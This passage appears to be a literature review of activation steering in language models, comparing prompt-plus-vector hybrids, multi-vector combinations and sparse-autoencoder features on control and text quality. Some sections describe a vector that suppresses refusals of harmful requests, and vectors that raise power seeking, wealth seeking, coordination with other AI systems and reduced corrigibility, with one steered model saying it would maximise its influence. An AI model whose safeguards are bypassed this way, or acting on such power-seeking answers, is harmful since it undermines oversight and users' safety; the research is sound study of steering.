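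To check their automatic measures, the researchers also had GPT-5-mini rate 250 summaries at each steering strength for simplicity, faithfulness to the source and fluency, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Positive strengths push toward simpler language. The paper doesn't label these summaries as hybrids, so they presumably come from the vector alone.

| Strength | Simplicity | Faithfulness | Fluency |
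|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

At a strength of 0.5, the vector had already made the text about as simple as it could. Higher strengths made it no simpler and eventually ruined the summaries. Fluency fell earlier and further than faithfulness, so the pattern of invented facts appearing before repetition may hold for sentiment but not for readability.

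### Whether the hybrid has the best trade-off

Braun and colleagues mainly compared the methods at equal strength, where the hybrid gave more control but also reduced text quality more. When steering topic in one Qwen model, for example, the hybrid reduced similarity to the reference summaries more than the vector alone did, especially at strengths above 1. This comparison therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that the hybrid offers the best balance between control and quality.

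The paper shows the hybrids' text quality in charts, without a table of scores. It describes the loss of quality as minor for sentiment and mild for readability, except that words were repeated more when the language became simpler. For topic, quality declined at strengths above 1. Below that, the hybrid focused the summary on the topic more than the vector did, with minimal loss of quality.

The case for the hybrid is stronger when the methods are compared at equal control. In Gemma 12B, that means comparing a hybrid at strength 0.5 with a vector alone at 1.5. In GPT-5-mini's ratings of readability steering, fluency fell from 0.99 at strength 0.5 to 0.69 at 1.5. If sentiment steering has a similar effect and the prompt does little harm, the hybrid should produce clearly better text. The difference might be smaller than these ratings suggest, because sentiment steering in Llama 8B left similarity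 to the references stable up to 1.5. The main benefit of the lower strength could therefore be fewer invented facts.

The hybrid therefore probably beats the vector alone at equal quality, at least for sentiment, but it hasn't been shown to beat a good prompt. Each prompt in this study was a short phrase without examples, and the prompts had almost no effect on quality. A longer instruction, or a sample summary in the desired tone, might have reached a sentiment of 0.5 without a vector. The researchers tuned the vector's strength over eleven values but used a fixed set of prompts.

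The result for larger models is also incomplete. In the Llama family, the hybrid became more effective from 1B to 8B, which Braun and colleagues attribute to better instruction following. That would make the prompt more effective and could leave less for the vector to add. Their charts support the claim that hybrids work in larger models, but showing whether the vector is still worth adding would require comparing the hybrid with the encouraging prompt alone, at a steering strength of 0. The paper's tables of prompting scores cover only Llama 1B and have no hybrid column.

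Measuring quality by similarity to a neutral reference is also a problem, because a summary that emphasises the good news in an article will resemble the reference less, even when every sentence is accurate. Braun and colleagues note this about sentiment prompts. Some of the apparent loss of quality from a hybrid may therefore be the intended effect of steering. An invented detail may also barely lower the score if the rest of the wording is close to the reference.

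They also tried switching the vector off on tokens where the activation already resembled the target behaviour more than the average positive example did. In Gemma 4B, this reduced the damage but also weakened control. Such a rule might suit a hybrid, since a prompt that was already working would switch the vector off more often, but they report no test of this.

### Vectors on top of written instructions

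Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, tested requirements for an answer's format, its length, and the words it must include or avoid, all of which a script can check. They used requests from IFEval and four chat models with up to 9 billion parameters (Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Mistral 7B).

To build a vector, they ran the same request with and without the instruction, took the difference between the activations at the last token, and averaged it over many requests. They then scaled the result to length 1. For format instructions, the strength varies with the activation:

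c = z̄ − h·u

Here u is the scaled vector, h is the current activation, and z̄ is the average of h·u on requests that contain the instruction. If z̄ is 12, the software adds 7u when h·u is 5, but only u when h·u is 11. This resembles clamping an SAE feature. It should make hybrids safer, because the vector adds little when a written instruction has already moved the activation most of the way to z̄, so the two are less likely to overshoot together.

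The next table gives the results with and without the written instruction. A gain counts as statistically clear if it would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

| Requirement | Vector without the instruction | Vector with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Format | From about 10% to about 30% correct; clear in all four models | Noticeable gain in two of four models; clear only in Phi-3 |
| Maximum length | Shorter answers as strength rises | Clear gain at every limit from one to five sentences |
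| Include a word | Gain in both models tested; not clear | Gain in both models; not clear |
| Exclude a word | Clear gain in both models tested | Gain in both models; clear only in Gemma 2 2B |

On format, the written instruction alone reached between 60% and 90%, depending on the model. This was far better than the vector alone, so the hybrid should be compared with the instruction. The hybrid did better than the instruction in some cases, usually modestly. Heyman and Vandeputte found a similar result when they added vectors to IFEval's formatting instructions.

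Stolfo and colleagues also report gains from combining written instructions with vectors in the base Gemma models, which had no chat training. In the 2B model, a vector from the chat version worked better than one from the base model itself.

Like Heyman and Vandeputte's format vectors, these vectors can't supply details that vary between requests. For example, the vector for ending an answer with a particular sentence did poorly because that sentence differs between requests.

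A single steering vector for brevity shortened Phi-3's answers more as its strength increased. When asked for a film plot, the model wrote 324 words at a strength of 0, 81 at 20 and 23 at 40. To set a specific limit, the researchers then wrote one into the prompt, such as three sentences at most, and added the vector at a strength of 20. Compliance rose at all five limits they tried.

However, a vector that shortens answers helps them meet a maximum length even if it has no connection with the number in the prompt. Stolfo and colleagues found that lengths still varied and that the answers weren't too short, and they also reported positive results for exact lengths. They didn't compare the vector with the obvious alternative of adding a request to be brief.

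To exclude a word, they first built a vector from instructions not to use it, but this vector promoted the word. Naming a word in order to forbid it evidently leaves a trace of the word in the activations. They therefore built a vector for including the word and subtracted it. In one example, Phi-3 or Gemma was told not to use the word "step" but ended its guide with "By following these steps". With the vector subtracted, the closing line referred to a guide instead.

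This is a good reason to combine the methods. The prompt can state the prohibition while the vector reduces the word's probability, which the prompt may fail to do. Each vector works for only one known word, though twenty examples were enough to build one.

### What the instructions cost

Stolfo and colleagues measured quality by having GPT-4o write five yes-or-no questions about what a good answer to each request should contain. GPT-4o then answered those questions for each response, and the score was the share of yes answers. It didn't see the formatting or length instruction, so it judged only how well the response dealt with the underlying request.

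When the written instruction was present, adding the vector lowered quality slightly in most models. Without the instruction, the vector lowered quality a little more, about as much as adding the instruction to the prompt did. Some of the loss comes from the requirement itself, because an answer that follows a tight restriction is often less complete, whichever method is used to enforce it.

Average scores hide some severe failures. Stolfo and colleagues also report a few answers that were repetitive or contained nonsense, even though they had used a perplexity check when choosing the layers. Occasional nonsense could still outweigh the few points of compliance that a developer gains by adding a vector.

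As with the summaries, the pair often beats the prompt alone at the settings tested, but the study doesn't compare it with a more emphatic prompt at the same text quality. The gains are credible, especially for length and forbidden words, because quality drops only slightly on average. Still, a more emphatic prompt might have achieved some of them.

### Two requirements at once

Stolfo and colleagues ran a small test of combining steering vectors in Phi-3. In one experiment they steered for a format and a shorter answer together, and in another for lowercase text and the absence of a word. They applied each vector at the layer where it had worked best alone. They didn't add the vectors into one because other researchers had found this largely unsuccessful.

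Compliance with both requirements rose in each pair, with and without written instructions. The improvement was statistically clear only for the pair of lowercase text and word exclusion, and only without written instructions. Improvement is easier to achieve in that condition because the unsteered model's prompt doesn't include the requirements.

The test shows that two vectors can be useful in the same run, but without each vector's score alone on the same requests, it is weak evidence about interference. The results for the pairs also lack separate quality scores. Both pairs combined requirements that are easy to satisfy together, and Stolfo and colleagues expect more trouble when instructions conflict.

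### Damage that a fluency score misses

Both studies used a few measures of quality, and a wider set can change the ranking of methods. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SteerScope, a suite of 15 measures. Eleven cover side effects on fluency, relevance to the question, knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, truthfulness, compliance with IFEval's instructions, two kinds of social bias, vulnerability to harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones.

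They tested 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using up to 500 AxBench concepts as targets. The table shows results for five of the methods on English questions in the 9B model. All three scores run from 0 to 2 and are relative to the unsteered model, so a negative loss is an improvement.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept by another model | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
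| Fixed one-sentence prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| Difference-of-means vector | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained vector | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| PSR, all layers | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

With the fixed prompt, the answers drifted well away from the questions because the model was instructed to include the concept "even if it is not related to the question". A fluency score alone would not show this side effect. ReFT-r1's relevance score fell by nearly half the scale, but its fluency score fell by only about a tenth. Perplexity and counts of repeated phrases can't detect when a model writes fluently about the wrong subject.

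The results for the two prompts also qualify the finding of Braun and colleagues that prompting has a negligible effect on quality. Braun and colleagues prompted for a tone or level of language that suited the task. The fixed prompt in SteerScope called for much more control over content, and it reduced relevance more than the PSR model did, with about the same gain in the concept. Hybrids therefore need to be compared with stronger prompts, but those prompts may also reduce quality, so the comparison needs to measure their text quality at different levels of control.

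Yang and colleagues averaged the eleven side effects with equal weight. By that measure, every activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt written for that concept also did more damage. PSR at all layers expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt, with an average loss of 11% of the scale in the 2B model and 12% in the 9B model. A user who needs more control may accept that damage.

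The conclusion doesn't depend much on weighting the measures equally. The researchers drew a million random sets of weights, uniformly over all possible sets, and in more than 99.8% of them no other method both had a stronger effect than the prompt and did less damage. When they favoured sets that put most of the weight on a few measures, this was true in 89% of sets for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one.

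The ranking of methods by refusal of harmless requests had little or no relation to the rankings on most other measures, and was sometimes negatively correlated with them. A method that leaves fluency and knowledge intact may therefore still make the model refuse questions it should answer. Weak steering occasionally improved a score. In the 2B model, some vectors raised accuracy on MMLU, and reversing them removed the gain or turned it into a loss, which suggests that the concepts were related to the questions.

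Tests in English can also understate how much steering harms text quality. Yang and colleagues repeated some tests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. In the 2B model, steering with the difference-of-means vector expressed the concept about as well as in English, but the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. The written prompt lost only 0.20 in relevance and 0.02 in fluency in those languages. Someone who tunes a hybrid on English text could easily choose a vector strength that is too high for other languages.

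These scores come from GPT-4o-mini, an imperfect judge. In the earlier AxBench study, which used the same rubric, its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.58, about as well as the human raters' ratings correlated with one another (0.57). This level of agreement is adequate for averages over hundreds of concepts, but it makes small differences between methods unreliable.

None of the 23 methods in SteerScope combines a prompt with a vector at run time. The PSR models come closest, since they learn from answers that a prompt produced, but they run without the prompt. The suite would still be a good test of hybrids. In the 9B model, the written prompt raised the concept score by 1.08 with very little loss of text quality, while the PSR model raised it by 1.41 with a larger loss. Adding a weak PSR vector to that prompt would show whether a hybrid can reach 1.41 with less damage to the text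 than either the PSR model or the more forceful fixed prompt causes.

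## Experiments with several vectors at once

When researchers add several steering vectors in the same run, each vector usually loses some of its effect, anywhere from very little to nearly all of it. Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in how strongly researchers applied the vectors, which behaviours they paired, and whether they compared the combination with single vectors or with a prompt.

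### Merging five vectors or spreading them over layers

Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) ran one of the first systematic tests in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*. They tried to steer Llama 2 7B Chat on five behaviours: myopia, wealth seeking, agreeableness, anti-immigration views and political sycophancy. They built a CAA vector for each behaviour from about 500 two-choice questions, then measured how often the model picked the answer that shows the behaviour. Used alone, four of the vectors could make their behaviour more or less frequent, but the sycophancy vector had almost no effect.

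They then merged all five vectors into one at layer 15. They tried eight versions, varying whether they weighted each vector by the strength that worked best for it alone, whether they summed or averaged the vectors, and whether they added or subtracted the result. Only myopia still changed substantially in the intended direction, though one weighted sum raised it whether added or subtracted. Wealth seeking barely changed. Anti-immigration answers generally became rarer with the merged vector added and more common with it subtracted, the reverse of the intended effect. Some versions made the model give the same answer to nearly every question.

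Arithmetic may explain part of this failure. An unweighted average of five vectors gives each one a fifth of its strength, so a weak effect could come from dilution rather than interference. In the weighted version used for subtraction, sycophancy had a weight of 5, while the other four behaviours had a combined weight of 4.5. If the vectors had similar lengths, the sycophancy vector contributed by far the most, even though it didn't work on sycophancy itself.

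Spreading the vectors over layers gave better results. Van der Weij and colleagues added one vector at each layer from 11 to 15, using the same strength for all of them and varying it from −2 to 2. Myopia and wealth seeking changed about as much as they had with single vectors. The effects on agreeableness and anti-immigration views were smaller and erratic, and agreeableness changed in the wrong direction at low strengths. At strengths of 1 and −1, the model's accuracy at predicting the next token of ordinary text and code fell by only a couple of percentage points.

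Spreading vectors over neighbouring layers is similar to merging them, because the residual stream after layer 15 contains all five vectors in either case. But when the vectors are spread, each one is added at the layer it was taken from, and the layers in between can respond to the vectors added earlier. The comparison also favoured spreading, because the researchers tested 81 strengths for the spread vectors but only one for each merged version. This may have given them a better chance of finding a strength that worked for the spread vectors.

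### Adding vectors for related goals

In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had more success with sums of two vectors in the same Llama model. Instead of averaging activations, they trained each vector so that adding it made answers that show the behaviour more probable than opposite answers, and subtracting it did the reverse. GPT-4 then rated free-text answers from 1 to 4 for how strongly they showed the behaviour.

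| Behaviour | No steering | Its own vector | Sum of two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power seeking | 1.67 | 2.38 | 2.67 |
| Wealth seeking | 1.46 | 1.89 | 2.30 |
| Accepting a less helpful, harmless and honest goal | 1.50 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| Hallucination | 1.37 | 2.64 | 3.24 |

The first two behaviours formed one pair and the last two the other. In both pairs, each behaviour became stronger than under its own vector alone, which Cao and colleagues describe as synergy.

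This is at best a partial success, because each sum also steers more strongly than either vector alone. Cao and colleagues didn't test a single vector at the strength of the sum or report coherence scores for the sums. The power and wealth vectors probably point in similar directions. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.73 between ordinary difference-of-means vectors for these two behaviours in the same model. If the trained vectors have the same cosine similarity and equal lengths, their sum moves the activation 1.73 times as far along the power direction as the power vector alone. The power vector at a strength of 1.73 might then have scored just as well.

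Cao and colleagues give one example at equal total strength. They asked the model whether it would accumulate wealth for itself. With the wealth vector at a strength of 2, the model wrote only about profits and earnings. With both vectors at a strength of 1 each, it also said it would use its resources to maximise its influence in the world. The combination added content that the stronger single vector did not, though one answer proves little.

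Merging vectors is less risky when they all serve the same goal. In an early experiment posted on an online forum, the experimenter tried to make GPT-2-XL write about weddings. The score was GPT-3's probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether a text mentioned weddings. The three best vectors did well on different prompts. Their average scored higher than any of the three alone, and it rarely did worse than the separate vectors on individual prompts.

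The experimenter gave each vector a third of the usual strength, so the combined vector was no larger than the single vectors were on average. The improvement therefore can't come from stronger steering. It fits the geometric argument for averaging imperfect estimates of one direction. The experiment covered only one topic and a handful of prompts. The experimenter also used the same test to choose the three vectors and to evaluate their average, and checked fluency only by reading samples.

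### Combining 36 writing styles

Most of these tests used behaviours picked because they steer well. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) instead took 36 style preferences from an existing benchmark for personalised writing, such as a formal tone, rhetorical questions, rhyme, emojis and the style of a screenplay. They tested the chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

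To build each vector, the researchers had the model answer general questions under instructions to show or avoid the style. They kept the answers that a judge model confirmed had followed the instructions, then took the difference between the two groups' average activations. For each style, they chose the layer (16 or 20) and strength that produced the strongest style while keeping average coherence on five questions at 75 out of 100 or higher.

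Many vectors worked poorly even when used alone. Vectors for bullet points, step-by-step structure, and formal and informal tones steered well in both models, but those for rhyme, screenplay format, tweets and conditional sentences did not. This may be because a style like rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines, while a vector acts on every token. Many vectors also lost much of their effect when the task changed from short questions to summaries and emails.

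Subbiah and colleagues compared four ways of combining vectors. In the formulas below, v₁ and v₂ are the two vectors, α₁ and α₂ are the strengths chosen separately for each, and u₁ and u₂ are the same vectors scaled to length 1.

| Method | What the software adds to the activations |
|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | α₁v₁ + α₂[v₂ − (v₂·u₁)u₁] |
| Different layers | α₁v₁ at one layer, α₂v₂ at another |
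| Tuned mean | (α₁v₁ + α₂v₂)/2 |
| Unit norm | α(u₁ + u₂)/2 |

The orthogonalised method removes the part of the second vector that points along the first. For example, if u₁ is (1, 0) and v₂ is (3, 4), v₂ becomes (0, 4). The different-layers method applies each vector at its own best layer. If both have the same best layer, the second vector is applied one layer down. The unit-norm method replaces the separately chosen strengths with one α for every pair, about twice the average length of the steering vectors at that layer.

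The next table gives the results for pairs of vectors. The style score is the average for the two styles. The drop is relative to the scores of the same vectors used alone, which averaged about 76 in Qwen and 72 in Llama.

| Method | Qwen style | Qwen drop | Qwen coherence | Llama style | Llama drop | Llama coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | 46.8 | 28.5 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
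| Different layers | 49.9 | 26.6 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | 45.4 | 29.9 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | 36.5 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | 56.4 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method weakened the styles by 16 to 40 points, and coherence ranged from 37 to 97. In Qwen, the unit-norm method at layer 20 produced stronger styles and more coherent text than the three methods that used the separately chosen strengths. In Llama, its styles were a few points weaker than theirs, but its text was much more coherent.

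The first three methods have poor coherence partly because of how the vectors were tuned. Subbiah and colleagues had set each vector to the highest strength that kept the text coherent, so a single vector already did most of the damage the text could take. To do no more damage than one vector at full strength, two perpendicular vectors of equal length would each have to drop to about 71% of their strength. The researchers didn't retune the strengths for each pair, which would have required a large search.

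This doesn't explain the low coherence of the tuned mean, since averaging two perpendicular vectors should produce a shorter vector. Coherence is probably low because the tuned mean and the orthogonalised method only apply when the two styles have the same best layer. For all other pairs, the researchers used the different-layers method, so the first three rows of the table include some of the same runs. The rows are therefore also a poor test of whether removing overlap helps.

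### Why coherence rose with more vectors

Subbiah and colleagues then combined up to four vectors on the benchmark's own tasks. For news summaries, the four preferences were a step-by-step structure, similes, ampersands instead of "and", and the style of a children's book. GPT-4o rated how well the output matched each preference, from −2 to 2. Scores fell with every added vector, and most methods scored zero or below with four.

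Under the unit-norm method, however, the text became more coherent as the number of vectors grew, because averaging more vectors while α stays fixed makes the push smaller. The figures below are for perpendicular vectors in Qwen at layer 20, where α was 58.

| Vectors | Length of the push | Movement along each direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 58 |
| 2 | 41 | 29 |
| 3 | 33 | 19 |
| 4 | 29 | 14.5 |

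Going from two vectors to four halves the squared length of the combined vector, which should roughly halve the damage to coherence, but it also halves the movement toward each style. Coherence should therefore improve and the styles should weaken even if the vectors don't interfere with one another.

Each style received only a weak push. Because α is twice the length of an average vector, each style in a pair gets a push of about one ordinary vector's length, equivalent to a strength of 1. With four styles, each gets half of that. The search for single vectors had allowed strengths above 5. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that α should rise with the number of vectors, which is surely right, though they note that this adds another setting to tune. Raising α in proportion to √n would keep the length of the combined push constant, while raising it in proportion to n would keep each style's push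 constant but make the combined push longer.

The study therefore shows convincingly that common methods for combining style vectors don't work without retuning. It provides less evidence about how well a retuned combination could do. It also has no prompt baseline, even though current chat models can usually follow a written request for bullet points and a formal tone.

### Language, brevity and refusals

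*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion with a different set of behaviours. The researchers combined a vector for the language of the answer, one for conciseness, and one that suppresses refusals of harmful requests. They tested Llama-3.1 chat models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 chat models with 14 and 32 billion.

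They suspected that earlier combinations had failed because the layers and strengths were badly chosen. They therefore scaled every vector to length 1, tested each one alone at four layers and five strengths, and used each vector's best setting in the combinations. Language vectors worked best at the earliest layer tested and had almost no effect at the latest.

Kang and colleagues used a different measure for each property. An answer counted as in the target language if a classifier gave that language a probability above 95%. The conciseness score was the fraction by which the answer was shorter than the unsteered one, so an answer a quarter as long scored 0.75. A safety classifier scored refusal suppression, and a judge model scored relevance and coherence together. They took the harmonic mean of the measures that applied and compared it with the score from a prompt that asked for the same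 properties.

| Combination | Average score compared with the prompt |
|---|---|
| Language and refusal suppression | Higher in all four models |
| Language and conciseness | Generally lower |
| All three | Higher in all four models |

The results varied considerably between target languages, most of all for the three vectors together.

The pattern depends heavily on how well the prompt did. Chat models often refuse when a prompt asks them to comply with a harmful request, as Kang and colleagues note, and a single low score greatly reduces the harmonic mean. For example, a prompt that scored 0.95 for language, 0.95 for relevance and 0.10 for refusal suppression would have a harmonic mean of only 0.25. Both combinations that beat the prompt included refusal suppression. When the models did not resist any part of the prompt, as with language and conciseness, the prompt usually did better.

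The comparison was also uneven because the researchers could choose from 20 settings for each vector, while each prompt had three wordings. However, the combinations reused settings chosen for single vectors, which had not been tuned for use together. The combinations still worked in four fairly different models, which is evidence that some vectors can be used in the same run without much retuning.

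Text quality remains uncertain. Without the conciseness vector, answers stopped after 64 tokens, too early to show whether longer text would stay coherent. The paper's example of a successful short German answer, about vaccination, contains the ungrammatical phrases "Kein Infektion" and "Kein Krankheit", so an answer can evidently count as successful despite small errors that a German reader would notice at once. For the three-way combination, Kang and colleagues measured every model's conciseness against the length of answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama, so those scores partly reflect how long each model's answers usually are.

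### Whether perpendicular vectors combine better

Kang and colleagues conjecture that their vectors combined well because the vectors are nearly perpendicular. All three pairs had cosine similarities close to zero at every depth, though language and conciseness overlapped slightly in the later layers. That pair was also the one that did worse than the prompt. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding refusal suppression to language steering lowered the score only for German and Russian, the two languages whose vectors were most similar to the refusal vector in the later layers.

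These observations only weakly support the conjecture. The cosines hardly vary, so the study can't show what happens when two vectors overlap strongly. A slight positive overlap should also help, according to the geometry of summed vectors. The overlap between language and conciseness appeared in late layers, while the language vector acted in an early one. This overlap was larger for languages that need more tokens per sentence, so Kang and colleagues suspected that it partly reflects text length rather than a shared behaviour. A simpler explanation for this pair's weaker result is that it had to beat a strong prompt.

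Ogasawara and colleagues provide a better test because their pairs of vectors range from nearly parallel to nearly perpendicular. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and two-choice questions, and scored each behaviour by the difference between the two answers' logits. To see how much a second vector disturbs the first behaviour, they varied the second vector's strength and calculated the standard deviation of the first behaviour's score. The table shows their results for wealth seeking with ordinary added vectors.

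| Second vector | Cosine with wealth seeking | Disturbance of wealth seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Power seeking | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Coordination with other AI systems | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Corrigibility | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Myopia | 0.03 | 0.57 |

Disturbance increased with overlap, but the nearly perpendicular myopia vector still caused almost three quarters as much disturbance as the power vector. Perpendicular vectors are evidently not independent in practice. Part of the disturbance probably comes from steering too strongly, since the researchers tested strengths up to twice the one at which each vector had its largest effect.

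Two vectors can also interfere with each other when they point in nearly the same direction. The vectors for power seeking and for coordination with other AI systems had a cosine of 0.87. Adding the power vector at full strength cut the coordination score to about half its peak, although the high cosine would suggest an increase. The two vectors together probably pushed the activation past the point where the coordination vector works best. Subtracting the power vector cut the score to about a fifth, as expected when two vectors nearly cancel.

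A practical example is a model that should be warm but not sycophantic. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the share of sycophantic answers from 85% to 46%, but it also lowered the share of warm answers from 61.5% to 26.5%. When Ogasawara and colleagues added a warmth vector as well, the share of warm answers rose only to 30%, less than half its level before steering.

Cosines can also overstate the side effects of a single vector. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for nervousness and carelessness had a cosine of about 0.6, but steering for nervousness changed carelessness only 18% as much as it changed nervousness. Similarly, Raj's measurements of side effects on fixed answers correlated only weakly with the cosine.

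*ORBIT* reports pairs of tone vectors that are nearly perpendicular at some layers of a model and strongly opposed at others, so the choice of layer partly determines how much two vectors interfere. Forcing vectors to be perpendicular doesn't always help. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that doing so for five personality traits removed the overlap but greatly weakened the steering, possibly because the traits rely on some shared meaning. An angle far from 90 degrees is therefore a useful warning sign, but nearly perpendicular vectors may still combine badly.

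### Why the results disagree

How well several vectors combine probably depends most on the behaviours they steer. An answer can be both short and in German without conflict, because one property concerns the number of words and the other the choice of them. A rhyming screenplay, or a tweet with long flowing sentences, is much harder to produce because both properties constrain the same few lines.

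Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B. They added both vectors at the same layer, each at the highest strength they had tested. They called a pair constructive if both traits scored at least 50 out of 100 and neither fell more than 20 points below its score with its own vector alone. They called a pair destructive if both traits fell more than 20 points, and dominant if one trait held up and the other did not.

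They also separated default traits, which the model shows strongly without steering, from traits that appear only with steering.

| Pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two default traits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One default trait | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| No default trait | 35 | 45 | 40 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that default traits act as anchors. But a default trait might survive because the model would show it anyway, even if its vector does nothing. The pairs without a default trait are the real test of combining vectors, and only 35 of those 120 kept both traits. Some of the failures were inevitable, since the 19 traits include opposites such as optimistic and somber. The high steering strengths must have caused others, but without coherence scores we can't tell whether a pair failed because its traits conflicted or because the steering broke the text.

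Strength also helps explain why Kang and colleagues had more success than Subbiah and colleagues. Subbiah and colleagues looked for the strongest style that left the text just coherent enough, which left no room for a second vector. Kang and colleagues chose the best balance between control and relevance, which probably left more room. Scaling vectors to length 1 makes no difference by itself if each vector then gets its own strength, which can compensate for the scaling. It matters when several vectors share one strength, as in the unit-norm method. Van der Weij and colleagues used one strength for five unscaled vectors, so any differences in length became differences in how strongly each vector was applied.

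The evidence on whether to apply vectors at separate layers is contradictory. Van der Weij and colleagues found that this worked better than merging the vectors, and Stolfo and colleagues used it with some success for their two pairs of instructions. But Subbiah and colleagues found that it gave the least coherent text of any method in Llama and the second least coherent in Qwen. Kang and colleagues credit much of their success to using each vector's best layer, but they never tried their pairs at a single layer, and two of the vectors in their three-way combination shared one. Settling the question would require an experiment that keeps the vectors and the total steering strength the same and changes only the layers where the vectors are applied.

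Braun and colleagues found that larger models cope better with strong single vectors, and the same may be true of several vectors at once, but size doesn't explain the disagreement. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the smallest model did worst at combining language with conciseness, but the 14-billion-parameter Qwen did best, ahead of models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. Subbiah and colleagues tested no models above 8 billion parameters, so how larger models would handle their style vectors is unknown.

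Finally, the studies use different baselines. Subbiah and colleagues compared each pair with single vectors, while Kang and colleagues compared theirs with prompts. A pair can lose a third of the effects its vectors have separately and still outperform a prompt that the model refuses to follow, and a pair that keeps those effects in full can do worse than a prompt that works.

*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026) compared vectors and prompts on requirements that models readily follow, such as answering in Spanish, in lowercase or in 10 to 50 words. With written instructions, Qwen3-8B met both requirements in a pair in 90.7% of answers for one set of pairs and 71.8% for a harder set. With combined CAA vectors, it met both in 1.6% and 0.5%. A judge model rated the quality of the few vector-steered answers that met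 both at 1.1 out of 5, compared with 4.9 for the prompts. Such low quality suggests that the vectors or their strengths were unsuitable, more than that two good vectors interfered with each other. The language vectors of Kang and colleagues show that careful tuning can produce far better results. But when combined with steering for conciseness, even those vectors generally scored below a prompt that asked for a short answer in the right language.

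## Experiments with sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives researchers thousands of directions, so they can steer with several at once without building a vector for each. On AxBench, prompting scores higher than steering with a single feature, even a carefully chosen one. Combining many features for one behaviour, or using features to build a steering vector, gives stronger control but often makes the text worse.

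### Features compared with prompts

Wu, Arora and colleagues introduced AxBench in 2025 and concluded that even simple baselines outperform SAEs at steering. In their prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction to include a concept, such as baseball, and the model being tested receives it along with an ordinary request, such as one for a poem. Prompting did much better than steering SAE features, and it also beat LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to its weights.

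Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underrated SAEs. They claim in the title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, but in their results SAEs perform nearly as well as LoRA and still worse than prompting.

They looked for better features in Gemma-2-9B using posts that users of eleven Stack Exchange forums had tagged by topic. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active, and treated a share above a threshold as a prediction that the post had a certain tag. They scored every pair of a feature and a tag by how well the predictions matched the actual tags, with a heavy penalty for false positives. They then dropped features that had little effect on the model's output and kept the 50 best remaining pairs.

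The table shows how the two studies differ, as Jørgensen and Hansen describe them. Both used the same ratings of concept, fluency and relevance.

| | AxBench | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Labelled automatically by a language model | Matched to tags that people had chosen |
| Strength | One value for all features | The best of 20 values for each feature |
| Sparsity of the SAE | Lower | The highest available |

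Feature choice seems to explain most of the improvement, and sparsity made little difference. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random features, using the features' automatic labels, they got results close to AxBench's. If they also tuned the strength of each random feature, tuning alone can't explain much of the improvement. The features they selected steered better than random ones even when both kept their automatic labels, so clearer concept names don't explain all of it either.

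The comparison with LoRA is less secure. The LoRA score comes from the original AxBench paper and was measured on that paper's concepts, while the new feature scores use Stack Exchange tags. Prompting scored higher on these tags than on the AxBench concepts, perhaps because the tags are simpler, and LoRA might have too. The selection also leaves out any concept that has no good feature, but a user who needs one of those concepts can't substitute another. The researchers couldn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well with its SAEs, so the result may be specific to Gemma.

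Features scored nearly as high as prompts on the concept rating alone, so the remaining gap must come mainly from fluency and relevance. In one example, the researchers clamped a feature for China and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. The model recommended sights in Beijing, and its response scored 2 for the concept, 0 for relevance and 0 overall. With a feature for alcohol, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French but then advised the user to drink responsibly, and the response scored 1.5 overall.

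The judge also missed some successes. When steered with a feature for Spain, the model wrote a code comment in Spanish, but the judge gave it 0 for the concept. Better judging might narrow the gap, but Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering a form of "controlled damage" and consider it less useful than prompting in production.

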